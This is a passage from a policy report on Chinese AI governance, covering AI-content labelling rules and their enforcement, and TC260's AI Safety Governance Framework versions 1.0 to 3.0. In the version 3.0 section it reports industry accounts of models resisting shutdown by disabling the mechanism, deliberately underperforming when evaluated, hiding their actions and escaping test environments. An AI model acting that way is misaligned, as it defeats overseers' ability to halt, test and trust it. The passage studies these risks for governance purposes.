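| Generating services | Put hidden labels in all files and visible labels on output that might mislead; keep the visible label when a user downloads or exports the file |
| Distribution platforms | Check uploads for hidden labels; add a notice to confirmed, possible and suspected AI content; give users a way to declare AI content |
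| App stores | Ask whether an app generates content with AI, and check its labelling documents |
| Users | Declare AI content when publishing it, and use the platform's label |
| Everyone | Don't maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or supply tools for doing so |

Companies must also submit their labelling documents during registration, which gives the CAC a chance to check the design before launch.

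The rules call a visible or audible label *explicit* and a machine-readable one *implicit*. Explicit labels must normally combine a reference to AI with the word "generated" or "synthesised". The standard, which Geopolitechs translated in full, sets the form for each medium:

| Medium | Form | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or "AI" in superscript | Beginning, middle or end | Clear font and colour |
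| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words, or a rhythm | Beginning, middle or end | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame | 5% of the shortest side, for 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame | 5% of the shortest side |
| Chat window or similar | Words | Beside the content, or elsewhere on the screen | Continuous display |

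The audio rhythm is short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Few listeners will recognise it unless someone tells them.

Article 9 lets a service provide a file without an explicit label if the user asks. An advertising agency, for example, may not want a caption across a picture it plans to edit. The service's user agreement must make clear that the user is then responsible for labeling, and the service must keep logs for at least six months, including who received the file. According to the CAC, the user must declare that the content is AI-generated and add an explicit label before publishing it. The implicit label stays in the file.

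### What the hidden label contains

The implicit label sits in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the picture or sound. Its name must include "AIGC", short for AI-generated content, and it has seven fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly, 3 for suspected |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generating service |
| ProduceID | The service's unique number for this item |
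| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the service, such as a digital signature |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the distribution platform |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for this item |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform |

When the generating service first writes the label, it puts its name and number in both its own fields and the platform's. The platform supplies its own details when someone uploads the file.

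Metadata is easy to add, but a screenshot or screen recording produces a new file without it. A digital signature would let a platform detect tampering with the metadata, but signatures are optional. A watermark embedded in the image or sound would survive more kinds of copying. The CAC didn't make watermarks compulsory because they were still technically difficult and might raise companies' costs. For the same reasons, it didn't require hidden marks inside text.

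### A car crash that never happened

Suppose a man uses a registered service to make a 20-second video of a branded car bursting into flames. The picture is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, so the words "AI-generated" must be at least 54 pixels high and stay on screen for at least the first two seconds. He cuts off those two seconds and uploads the rest to a video platform. What the platform must do depends on what it finds, in this order:

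1. **Confirmed.** The editing software kept the metadata, and the Label field contains a 1. The platform must add a notice that the video is AI-generated.
2. **Possible.** The man made a screen recording, so the metadata is gone, but he ticks the box for AI content. The platform must add a notice that the video may be AI-generated.
3. **Suspected.** There is no metadata and he ticks nothing, but the platform's software detects traces of AI, such as flames that flicker unnaturally. The platform must add a notice that it suspects AI.
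4. **No finding.** The software detects nothing, and the video goes out without a notice.

In the first three cases, the platform also writes its name, an item number and the result into the metadata so that the next platform can read them.

A user who admits using AI gets a weaker notice than one who says nothing and leaves the metadata in place, which is slightly odd. The regulators probably wanted to allow for false declarations, since people sometimes pass off real footage as AI-made. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) includes the case of a man who falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated.

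Article 6 covers files whose label clearly identifies them as AI-generated and files with no label, but it leaves at least one case unclear. If the first platform wrote a 3 for "suspected" and someone reposts the file elsewhere, the second platform finds an implicit label that doesn't confirm the file is AI-generated. The article also sets no accuracy requirement for the detection software, although the third outcome depends entirely on it.

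### Compliance since September 2025

The large companies changed their products around the deadline. According to a digest labelled as AI-generated in Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), the short-video app Douyin told creators to declare AI use and planned to detect undeclared use, and the developer Zhipu's chatbot began adding a disclaimer to text that users copy. In February 2026 the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, announced that it would tag undeclared AI posts itself and show them to fewer people. TMTPost (2026) reported that Xiaohongshu also threatened severe penalties for tutorials on removing labels.

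The CAC announced the first inspection results on 25 November 2025, nearly three months after the new rules took effect, and they were poor. The law firm Bird & Bird's newsletter, *China TMT*, lists the faults. Some apps that generate content had no visible labels or lost them on export. Others wrote no metadata or put it in the wrong place. Some platforms didn't check uploads for metadata, and some gave users no way to declare AI content. The CAC summoned the companies, set deadlines and had apps taken down.

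In the best-known case, the CAC announced action on 28 April 2026 against three products of ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and TikTok. The CAC found that they had not labelled AI content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) describes the products as the video editor Jianying, sold abroad as CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and chatting with virtual characters; and Jimeng AI, which generates images and video. *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (TechNode, 2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 measures on generative AI and the Labeling Measures among the rules they broke.

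The authorities summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered corrections and penalised the staff responsible. Chen and Cash of Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties. The announcement shows that the CAC will publicly name one of the country's biggest technology companies. That company had the resources to comply but still hadn't done so after almost eight months.

In September 2026 the CAC reported that a smaller company in Sichuan had a mini-program, an app that runs inside WeChat, with no visible labels, no metadata and no labels on exported files. The regulator ordered it offline. The firm had also skipped its security assessment, so the case may not prove that poor labelling can lead straight to removal, as HexCode (2026) claims in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*.

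Regulators have also added labelling requirements for particular media. In May 2026 the CAC told video platforms to make every uploader choose one of six tags before publishing: fictional, AI-generated, marketing, reposted, personal opinion, or no label needed. Journalists from the state broadcaster tested 12 platforms and found that ten enforced the choice, while JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao let people publish with a single tap (CCTV News, 2026, *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*). These 12 had been piloting the system since March, so others may be further behind. In September the broadcasting regulator said programmes using AI must also carry labels, according to 澎湃新闻's *广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加标识，严禁AI魔改* (2026).

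The largest published numbers come from campaigns against accounts and posts. The table draws on Bird & Bird, TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026), Li's *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (2026), Yicai Global (2026) and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

| Announced | Target | Accounts penalised | Items removed |
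|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AI impersonation of public figures to sell goods | Over 11,000 | Over 8,700 |
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | 13,421 | Over 543,000 |
| Early May 2026 | Accounts posting news without sources, AI labels or both | Over 98,000 | – |
| Mid-May 2026 | Fake or misleading short videos, since January | Over 68,000 | Over 520,000 |
| September 2026 | Misuse of AI, including false news, vulgar content and harm to minors | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million |

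Only the February campaign was mainly about missing labels. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls it the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became compulsory. But the violations also included invented stories and impersonation, so it's hard to tell how many people were punished just for not labeling a harmless video. The campaigns may overlap, so adding the rows together could count some cases twice.

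None of these figures gives a compliance rate. Measuring one would require sampling AI content on Chinese platforms and counting how much of it is labeled, and no independent study seems to have done this.

### How often labels appear and what viewers make of them

The best measurements of labeling come from Western platforms. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 recent posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using keywords related to AI and to social risks such as election interference. Experts examined 500 of them. The platforms had labeled only 33% of the posts that the experts judged to be deepfakes. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

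The same researchers also uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to the four platforms. This test is more relevant to China's rules because it isolates the metadata step. The platforms labelled 61% of the files that carried a standard signal that AI had made them. They also commonly stripped the signal afterwards, so anyone who reposted a downloaded file elsewhere would post a copy without it. China's rules address both problems by requiring platforms to check the metadata and add their own entry, but the CAC's first inspection found some Chinese platforms doing neither.

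Labelling in the West seems to be improving. The research group AI Forensics collected TikTok search results twice in June 2025. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that 58% of the AI content in the first sample and 41% in the second had no label. Creators had applied all but one of the labels found. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that platforms were applying a larger share themselves by the time of the 2026 audit. The two studies sampled posts differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

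Even when a label appears, it may have little effect. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a notice that ChatGPT had generated it, which the researchers worded to fit regulations including China's. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made readers less interested in the policy, but didn't change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation.

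The effect was small and isn't clearly a benefit. The label made people doubt an article because of its source, whether or not it was accurate. The CAC wants labels to help users identify false information, but knowing whether AI or a person wrote something doesn't establish whether it is true. The study also found that the label reduced the article's credibility less among readers who had first read a short text about generative AI. The effect on belief may be even weaker in China, where people now see these labels every day.

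Video may differ from text. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes an experiment in which people kept relying on a deepfake's content even after learning that it was fake, while other studies found that cues added to deepfakes made viewers less susceptible. It also reports a warning about a "boomerang effect", in which people come to assume that anything unlabelled is real. That would make partial labelling risky, because if a third of deepfakes carry a label, the other two thirds may look more trustworthy than before.

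### Labels in Europe and California

In 2025, Jin Bo, of a research institute under China's Ministry of Public Security, described labelling as an international norm and cited the EU's AI Act. The EU's labelling duties, which Rijsbosch and colleagues set out, didn't apply until summer 2026. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in 2025 to postpone its start and add duties for platforms.

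| | China | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, with four months' grace for existing systems | 2 August 2026; large platforms from 1 January 2027 |
| Hidden marks | In the metadata of all generated files | On all generated output | In images, audio and video from services with over a million monthly users |
| Visible labels | From the generating service, if output might mislead | From whoever uses AI to make a deepfake | An option that the service must offer its users |
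| Platforms | Must look for AI content and label it | No duty in Article 50 | Must detect and show origin data, and not knowingly strip it |
| Private individuals | Must declare AI content they publish | Exempt for personal, non-professional use | No duty to label |

All three systems combine a machine-readable mark with a notice for people. They differ most in how they treat platforms and private users. In the EU, a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to society and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one optional way to do so. China directly requires platforms to apply such marking. It also requires private users to declare AI-generated content, including, for example, a teenager posting a face-swap video, who would not be covered by Article 50.

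California relies less on warnings. AI generation services must give the public a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. From 2028, new cameras and phones sold in the state must also be able to mark genuine recordings. This might eventually help more than labelling fakes, because honest photographers have a reason to keep the mark.

China's labeling rules took effect first, by eleven months. Other jurisdictions did not necessarily copy them, since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before China issued the Labeling Measures.

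### Fraud, rumour and superintelligence

Labels work best with people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. Many who shared the picture of the child in the rubble presumably believed it was real, and a label might have stopped some of them. A scammer can avoid labeling by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on his own computer and adding no metadata. If he imitates a relative's face in a live video call, platforms have no upload to check. When a careful forger posts in public, platforms can rely only on detection software, which is the least reliable part of the system.

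The hidden label may be more useful to the police than to viewers. It records the company that generated the file and an item number, which the company can match to a user whose identity it had to verify. The Labeling Measures ask companies to share label information to help fight crime. The same information would also identify someone who made a satirical video of an official, which fits the broad meaning of *anquan*.

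Still, the police were catching people who spread rumours before the labelling rules took effect. They announced Xu's punishment months earlier, four days after he posted the gambling story. In August 2026 Xinhua reported 14 police cases of rumours about businesses, several involving AI, and most of the offenders received administrative penalties. Their offence was spreading a falsehood that harmed someone, which a label would hardly have excused.

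Labels give no information about the risks the transition plans focus on, such as whether a model could design a pathogen or evade its operators, and an AI system that had escaped control would have no reason to add one. China's required fields include the company's name and a number for the item, but they don't identify the model. California's hidden mark must include the system's name and version, so it would be more useful to an investigator trying to find out which model had caused an accident.

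China's labeling rules are indirectly relevant to the agent identifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues want. China has already made a whole industry adopt one machine-readable format, with seven fields and a fixed deadline, and could impose an agent identifier in much the same way. Judging by compliance so far, it would probably take well over a year to work properly, and the agents most worth tracing would be the least likely to carry an identifier.

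### The five questions applied to labels

1. **Legal force.** The format is a mandatory standard, and the basic duty comes from a department rule. The Labeling Measures themselves are a lesser document and borrow their penalties from other laws.
2. **Target.** Deception of the public: rumours, impersonation and fraud. Dangerous abilities are outside their scope.
3. **Timing.** Labels apply when a service generates content and again when someone publishes it. Nothing happens before training, and the only check before launch is a review of the labelling documents.
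4. **Who checks.** Platforms check uploads, app stores check apps, and the CAC and its local offices inspect them all. The CAC can order a product offline, and has done so.
5. **Evidence of use.** There is more than for registration, including named offenders, lists of faults and a press test of 12 platforms. The share of AI content in China that actually carries a label remains unknown.

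## The AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

TC260, the committee behind the registration test, has published the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework lists ways AI could cause harm and pairs them with technical safeguards and government policies. It includes biological weapons and AI that resists its operators, which the registration test has no questions about. The framework is voluntary, but it covers far more dangers than China's binding rules do, and regulators and standards writers can draw on it.

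### Three versions in three years

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Publisher | TC260 | TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre | TC260 |
| Principles | Four | Five, with one on preventing loss of control | Five |
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
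| Grading of risk | A call to grade AI systems | Three grading factors | The same three factors, with measures to match the grade |
| Main additions | – | Open-weight models, jobs, more on weapons and loss of control | AI agents, robots, self-improving AI, reports of models evading control |

According to the English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European standards office in China, TC260 originally meant the framework to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers. The initiative is China's 2023 statement of principles for governing AI worldwide.

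The CAC has guided the work. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the acknowledgements in version 2.0 include the country's most influential government-linked technical bodies, leading laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two bodies among the drafters, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. So the framework is probably a fair guide to what the regulator's experts and the larger companies can agree on, but a weaker guide to what the Party leadership would enforce.

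The framework has no legal force. Some English sources obscure this. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the document as "enacted", a word normally used for statutes. In an interview for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. Companies that adopt it may also find it easier to win users' trust.

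Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary guidance. They expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as partly a substitute for law. After its rules on generative AI, the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding ones, and TC260's revisions kept the regulator influential in the meantime.

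Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for a domestic audience. If it had written mainly for foreigners, the passages on catastrophe might be diplomacy, though a document can serve both domestic and diplomatic purposes. The CAC launched version 2.0 during the national cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly a week later would have provided a foreign audience, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. The main audience for version 3.0 is less clear. It also came out during cybersecurity week, in Jinan, but its English text takes up more pages than the Chinese, and it appeared shortly before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump at which AI was a likely subject.

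### Risks and the measures matched to them

TC260 describes its method as classifying risks, responding with technology, and governing comprehensively. Each version therefore lists risks, technical measures to address them, and policies that apply across both. It then gives advice for particular groups, which in version 3.0 are the people who develop models, build applications, run them and use them.

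The list has three classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from the technology, such as a model that invents facts or a chip with a hidden backdoor.
- **Application risks** come from use and misuse, such as an agent that exceeds its permissions or a criminal who uses AI to break into a network.
- **Derivative risks** are wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, and include AI escaping human control.

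Four principles date from version 1.0. Under them, regulators should tolerate innovation while keeping it safe, respond quickly as risks change, combine technology with management, and cooperate internationally. Version 2.0 added a fifth, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), that principle calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control.

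The same text makes innovation "the first priority" and managing risk the starting point of governance. It promises new technologies room for error through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. But it also says authorities should act promptly against risks to public rights, national security or human survival, and should study shared norms for catastrophic AI risks.

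Version 1.0 already covered the dangers that dominate the transition plans. TC260 warned that AI could reduce the expertise needed to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also described a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from people. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted its "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" at the time. China's official interest in such risks therefore predates 2025.

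Version 1.0 had limited countermeasures. It suggested addressing weapons risks by removing functions that people might abuse and tracing what they use a system for. It offered little against loss of control beyond emergency controls for AI in government, infrastructure and other sensitive fields. Developers could see that TC260 was worried about weapons, but the framework didn't explain how to test for the danger or what level of it was unacceptable.

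### Version 2.0

The second version dealt at length with open-weight models, which Chinese developers had released in large numbers. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks. A defect in one such model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own ends. To address these risks, TC260 proposed only that assessments of how flaws spread "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, which seems fair, because better assessments don't enable a developer to recall weights it has already published.

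Version 1.0 covered work in one vague sentence about AI changing traditional views of employment, fertility and education. Version 2.0 directly predicts "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". It also says people who rely on AI may become worse at learning, research and creative work, or emotionally dependent on it.

The passage on weapons became more specific. TC260 now discussed how terrorists might obtain dangerous knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. This might make a model less knowledgeable, but it doesn't address retrieval, because the model can still look up the excluded material.

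To address loss of control, version 2.0 recommends human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. It also recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" so that operators can halt a system at once in extreme situations. An appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first among its principles. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that the discussion of extreme risks was one of the most important changes.

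Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in this version and note that TC260 doesn't explain how the Party ranks them. Political content was still prominent, and they expected it to remain the priority in binding rules.

### Version 3.0

A year later, in the preface to version 3.0, TC260 described AI as moving from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". Much of the document deals with the consequences of this shift. The longest of its three appendices, at nine pages, covers managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

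Four groups of agent risks concern identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. They cover topics similar to those in a 90-page report on agents that TC260 published earlier in 2026. According to AI Safety in China, that report sorted 11 threats by an agent's abilities to perceive, plan, remember and act. It focused on near-term problems such as data leaks and cascading failures, but also included limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

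The government wants more agents, which helps explain the practical tone. Official opinions on agents aim to promote their "standardized application and innovative development", according to a machine translation that Sinocism edited. Version 3.0 also has a section on robots and other embodied AI. One risk it covers is that a single faulty machine in a factory or warehouse fleet could set off failures in the rest.

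The new passages most relevant to the transition plans concern what models have already done. TC260 lists unintended behaviour as an inherent risk and says a model may take permissions or resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box then summarises industry reports. Some models kept working after being ordered to shut down, in some cases by disabling the shutdown mechanism. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Still others broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real outside systems. TC260 does not name the models or their developers.

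These reports changed how the framework treats loss of control. In 2024 the framework listed it with the ethical risks, as a scenario about a self-aware machine. In 2026 a related problem appears among the first few risks, with no mention of self-awareness, because a model can evade control by pursuing an ordinary task too single-mindedly. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder for people to control, interrupt and properly test AI. This is a problem for the remedy in version 2.0, a one-click stop, which works only if the model can't tamper with it.

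In the preface, TC260 also says that AI is speeding up its own progress as models learn to optimise and improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. Amodei's essay and ControlAI's programme make a similar diagnosis, but Amodei and ControlAI want the law to slow or ban such progress, while TC260 asks people to watch it.

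TC260 is more alarmed about cybersecurity. Version 3.0 describes agents that start attacking other systems on their own while pursuing a legitimate goal. It also predicts that defences built on fixed rules and known attack patterns could fail as a whole.

The framework criticises both closed and open-weight models. Outsiders can't easily audit the safeguards of closed models, and users can't adjust them. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and nobody can repair every copy. The criticism of open-weight models applies to much of China's own industry, so the framework does more than defend Chinese business practice.

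Version 3.0's list of supply-chain risks includes "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. Version 1.0 contained a very similar complaint. Including this risk again shows how much *anquan* covers, because a chip shortage threatens China's security but does not make a model behave dangerously. The complaint also conflicts with Amodei's plan, which keeps export controls as a safeguard.

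### Grading an AI agent

A regulator grades a system's risk and then chooses protective measures to match. Version 3.0 lists three factors for the grading: the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. The wording allows for other factors.

TC260 wants each sector's authorities to adapt the method, so AI systems in hospitals and banks might face different tests. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme in version 2.0 as high-level and a bit bureaucratic.

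Suppose a company sells an agent that pays invoices. It reads a client's email, compares each invoice with the client's orders, and sends the money through the client's bank account without asking anyone. Three thousand small firms use it. A financial regulator might reason as follows:

1. **Setting.** The agent moves money and sees private accounts. A mistake could ruin a small firm but is unlikely to injure anyone. This points to a fairly high grade.
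2. **Level of intelligence.** The agent plans several steps, uses outside tools and acts without approval, so it carries more risk than a chatbot. Its job is narrow, which counts the other way.
3. **Scale.** Three thousand firms is a small share of the market, and a fault would hurt a limited number of people.

The agent would probably get a grade somewhere in the middle. The grade should fall if the agent only prepared payments for an accountant to approve. If a national bank offered the original version to 5 million firms, the model would be the same but the grade should rise, because one fault could send millions of payments to the wrong place.

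The four groups of agent risks can guide the choice of safeguards for an agent that pays bills. A thief might steal the agent's credentials. The agent might misunderstand an instruction to "clear all outstanding bills". A compromised tool might supply a false account number, and if the agent stores that number in its memory, it could keep paying the thief for months. Sensible safeguards would include narrow permissions, a spending limit, a check on new account numbers and a record of every payment.

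In June 2026, Xinhua's website, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and others published a separate, more detailed guide for assistant agents. Xinhua's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) explains the guide's five security levels, which range from basic protection to defence against persistent expert attackers. In principle, a regulator could combine these levels with TC260's grades for how risky an agent's use is, and require better-protected agents for riskier work. In finance, the guide requires human review of every operation that moves funds, so the invoice agent would have to change.

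TC260's method works less well for an AI laboratory's best unreleased model. Such a model is as intelligent as anyone can make it, but if 200 researchers use it to design its successor, the scale is tiny and the setting is an office. A regulator that gave the three factors equal weight might grade it lower than the bank's invoice service, though Scher and colleagues at MIRI would consider it far more dangerous. The regulator could avoid this by letting a very high level of intelligence settle the grade alone, but the principle as worded in version 3.0 doesn't require that.

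### No known stopping point

Version 1.0 sets no level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, at which a developer must stop training a model or may not release it. No such level appears in Sheehan and Singer's detailed account of version 2.0 or in the principles and risk descriptions of version 3.0. State media coverage of version 3.0 doesn't mention one either, though a rule that could halt a Chinese model would have been major news.

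The closest provision is in version 1.0, which proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning power passed "a certain threshold". Aguirre's plan has a similar requirement, but TC260 gave no number, and registering a system does not stop it.

The circuit breakers in version 2.0 stop only systems that are already running and going wrong. They don't set a threshold for when a model is too dangerous to build. Version 3.0 calls for timely measures against threats to human survival but doesn't specify the measures or who decides whether a threat is real.

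This may be deliberate. The grading method is meant to match safeguards to risk so that development can continue, and Wen says the level of safety measures should follow the specific risks that arise during innovation. Hendrycks and colleagues, who reject a voluntary moratorium, might find that reasonable. ControlAI and MIRI would not, because their plans depend on limits that apply before anyone has seen the danger.

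### From the framework to standards

Sheehan and Singer regard the framework as a preview of technical standards, and there is some evidence that it works this way.

| Date | Step | Connection with the framework |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | TC260 drafts an AI Safety Standards System | Maps the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 |
| September 2025 | The labelling standard takes effect | Finishes one of the items on that map |
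| Late September 2025 | TC260 invites organisations to help draft a grading standard | Develops the method in version 2.0, ten days after its release |
| First half of 2026 | TC260 publishes its report on agents | Covers much of what version 3.0 says about agents |

Work on standards followed quickly, with a plan four months after version 1.0 and a call for drafters ten days after version 2.0. TC260 has also set up a working group on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China (2025), plans for technical standards included risks from frontier models by early 2025.

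It's less clear how much the framework caused. The duty to label AI content and the detailed test for registration both predate version 1.0, so China would probably have had standards for them anyway. In these cases TC260 seems to have gathered work already under way into a single plan. The grading standard is a better example of something the framework started, but a call for drafters is an early step, and a year later version 3.0 still set out grading as principles in an appendix.

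China has made the least progress on catastrophic risks. The framework has listed weapons as a risk since 2024, but the 2025 revision of the registration standard dropped its only passage on them. Emergency-response guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. So far the standards have dealt mostly with content, labels and ordinary security, where companies and regulators already know what to check.

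In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre said that China urgently needs regular expert testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer assessment system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks.

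The second layer would go further than registration, which leaves outside assessment optional. If TC260 or the CAC required outside verification and gave the verifiers a test for dangerous abilities, the system would be much closer to what Amodei and Aguirre want. Li didn't specify who the outside bodies would be or whether they could stop a release.

### How worried the authorities are

In September 2026 the CAC warned about loss of control and the biological risks of AI. AI Safety in China made this the headline of its 10 September issue, four days before version 3.0 appeared. The warning carries more weight than one in a standards document because the CAC controls registration, but it gives companies no requirement to comply with.

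Sheehan and Singer had argued a year earlier that Chinese policy advisers were increasingly worried about such dangers. Their main evidence was that version 2.0 covered weapons more fully than version 1.0, added countermeasures against loss of control, and discussed open-weight models. But they also wrote that China gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice, and that its testing for frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States.

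CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry MIIT, took a different view in a November 2025 report, two months after version 2.0. It acknowledged that artificial general intelligence might escape human control but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority for governance. According to AI Safety in China, the reason was that the risk was unlikely in the near term. CAICT also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

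The two readings can both be right, because Sheehan and Singer describe a change in concern while CAICT ranks the risks. Officials can worry about loss of control more than they used to and still put fraud, data leaks and cyberattacks ahead of it. The ranking is better evidence of where money and staff would go than a list of 30 risks, which doesn't require anyone to choose between them. But it is evidence about only one institute. CAICT answers to a ministry that promotes the industry, and the framework comes from the CAC's side of the government.

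CAICT's argument depends on a forecast, and the planners at MIRI distrust such forecasts. Some of the evidence has also changed since November 2025. The reports in version 3.0 concern existing models, and they weaken the assumption that loss of control is only a future risk, though they don't show that general AI is about to seize control. CAICT might rank loss of control higher today.

Between 2024 and 2026, TC260 went from speculating about these dangers in a paragraph to citing reported incidents, and the regulator began to raise the same dangers under its own name. Sheehan and Singer's reading has held up well as a description of what officials and their advisers say, but it has much less support as a prediction of what they will require.

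Even the framework's usefulness to companies is uncertain. In January 2026, 16 months after version 1.0, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) still found that the industry urgently needed a comprehensive framework for action. CAICT had a reason to say this, since it was introducing its own proposal, but a company that read version 2.0 to learn which tests to run might well have agreed.

### The five questions applied to the framework

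1. **Legal force.** None. Regulators may use it as a benchmark, and parts of it can become binding if TC260 turns them into standards that a rule or regulator relies on.
2. **Target.** Almost everything, from invented facts and political content to job losses, weapons, export controls and loss of control. The framework is closer to the transition plans here than registration or labelling is.
3. **Timing.** It gives advice for every stage, including development before training ends. No known provision makes a developer stop at any of them.
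4. **Who checks.** At present nobody checks compliance with the framework as a whole. Officials want companies, outside bodies and regulators to share the work, but it is unclear whether the outside bodies could refuse a model.
5. **Evidence of use.** The standards plan of January 2025 and the call to draft a grading standard show that TC260 uses it. There is no public record of a company delaying or changing a model because of its grade.

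## Safety commitments and risk frameworks of Chinese AI companies

TC260's framework does not require developers to stop, so Chinese companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release. Seventeen of them signed safety commitments in December 2024. In 2026, two leading developers took more concrete steps with models that were good at hacking. One delayed publishing its model's weights, and the other deliberately made its model worse at cyberattacks.

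Western developers usually write such decisions into a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards apply to which dangerous abilities. The number of companies with such a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12 worldwide, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

### What the 17 companies promised

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by the industry ministry MIIT, organised the pledge, and CAICT, the ministry's research institute, announced it. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. Moonshot AI, the Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models, isn't on the original list.

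The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain six promises. Each company would name a leader responsible for safety, set up a specialised team and define "realistic safety risk baselines". Before every release or update, experts would red-team the model by simulating attacks on it. Companies would also watch for poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, test their infrastructure by trying to break into it, and tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and risks. They would also research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

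Under the commitment, tests of large models are supposed to concentrate on reasoning, decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where the companies hope to sell their products. The commitment doesn't mention testing whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. Companies already had to test their public chatbots before launch to register them, so the commitment may have changed little for those products.

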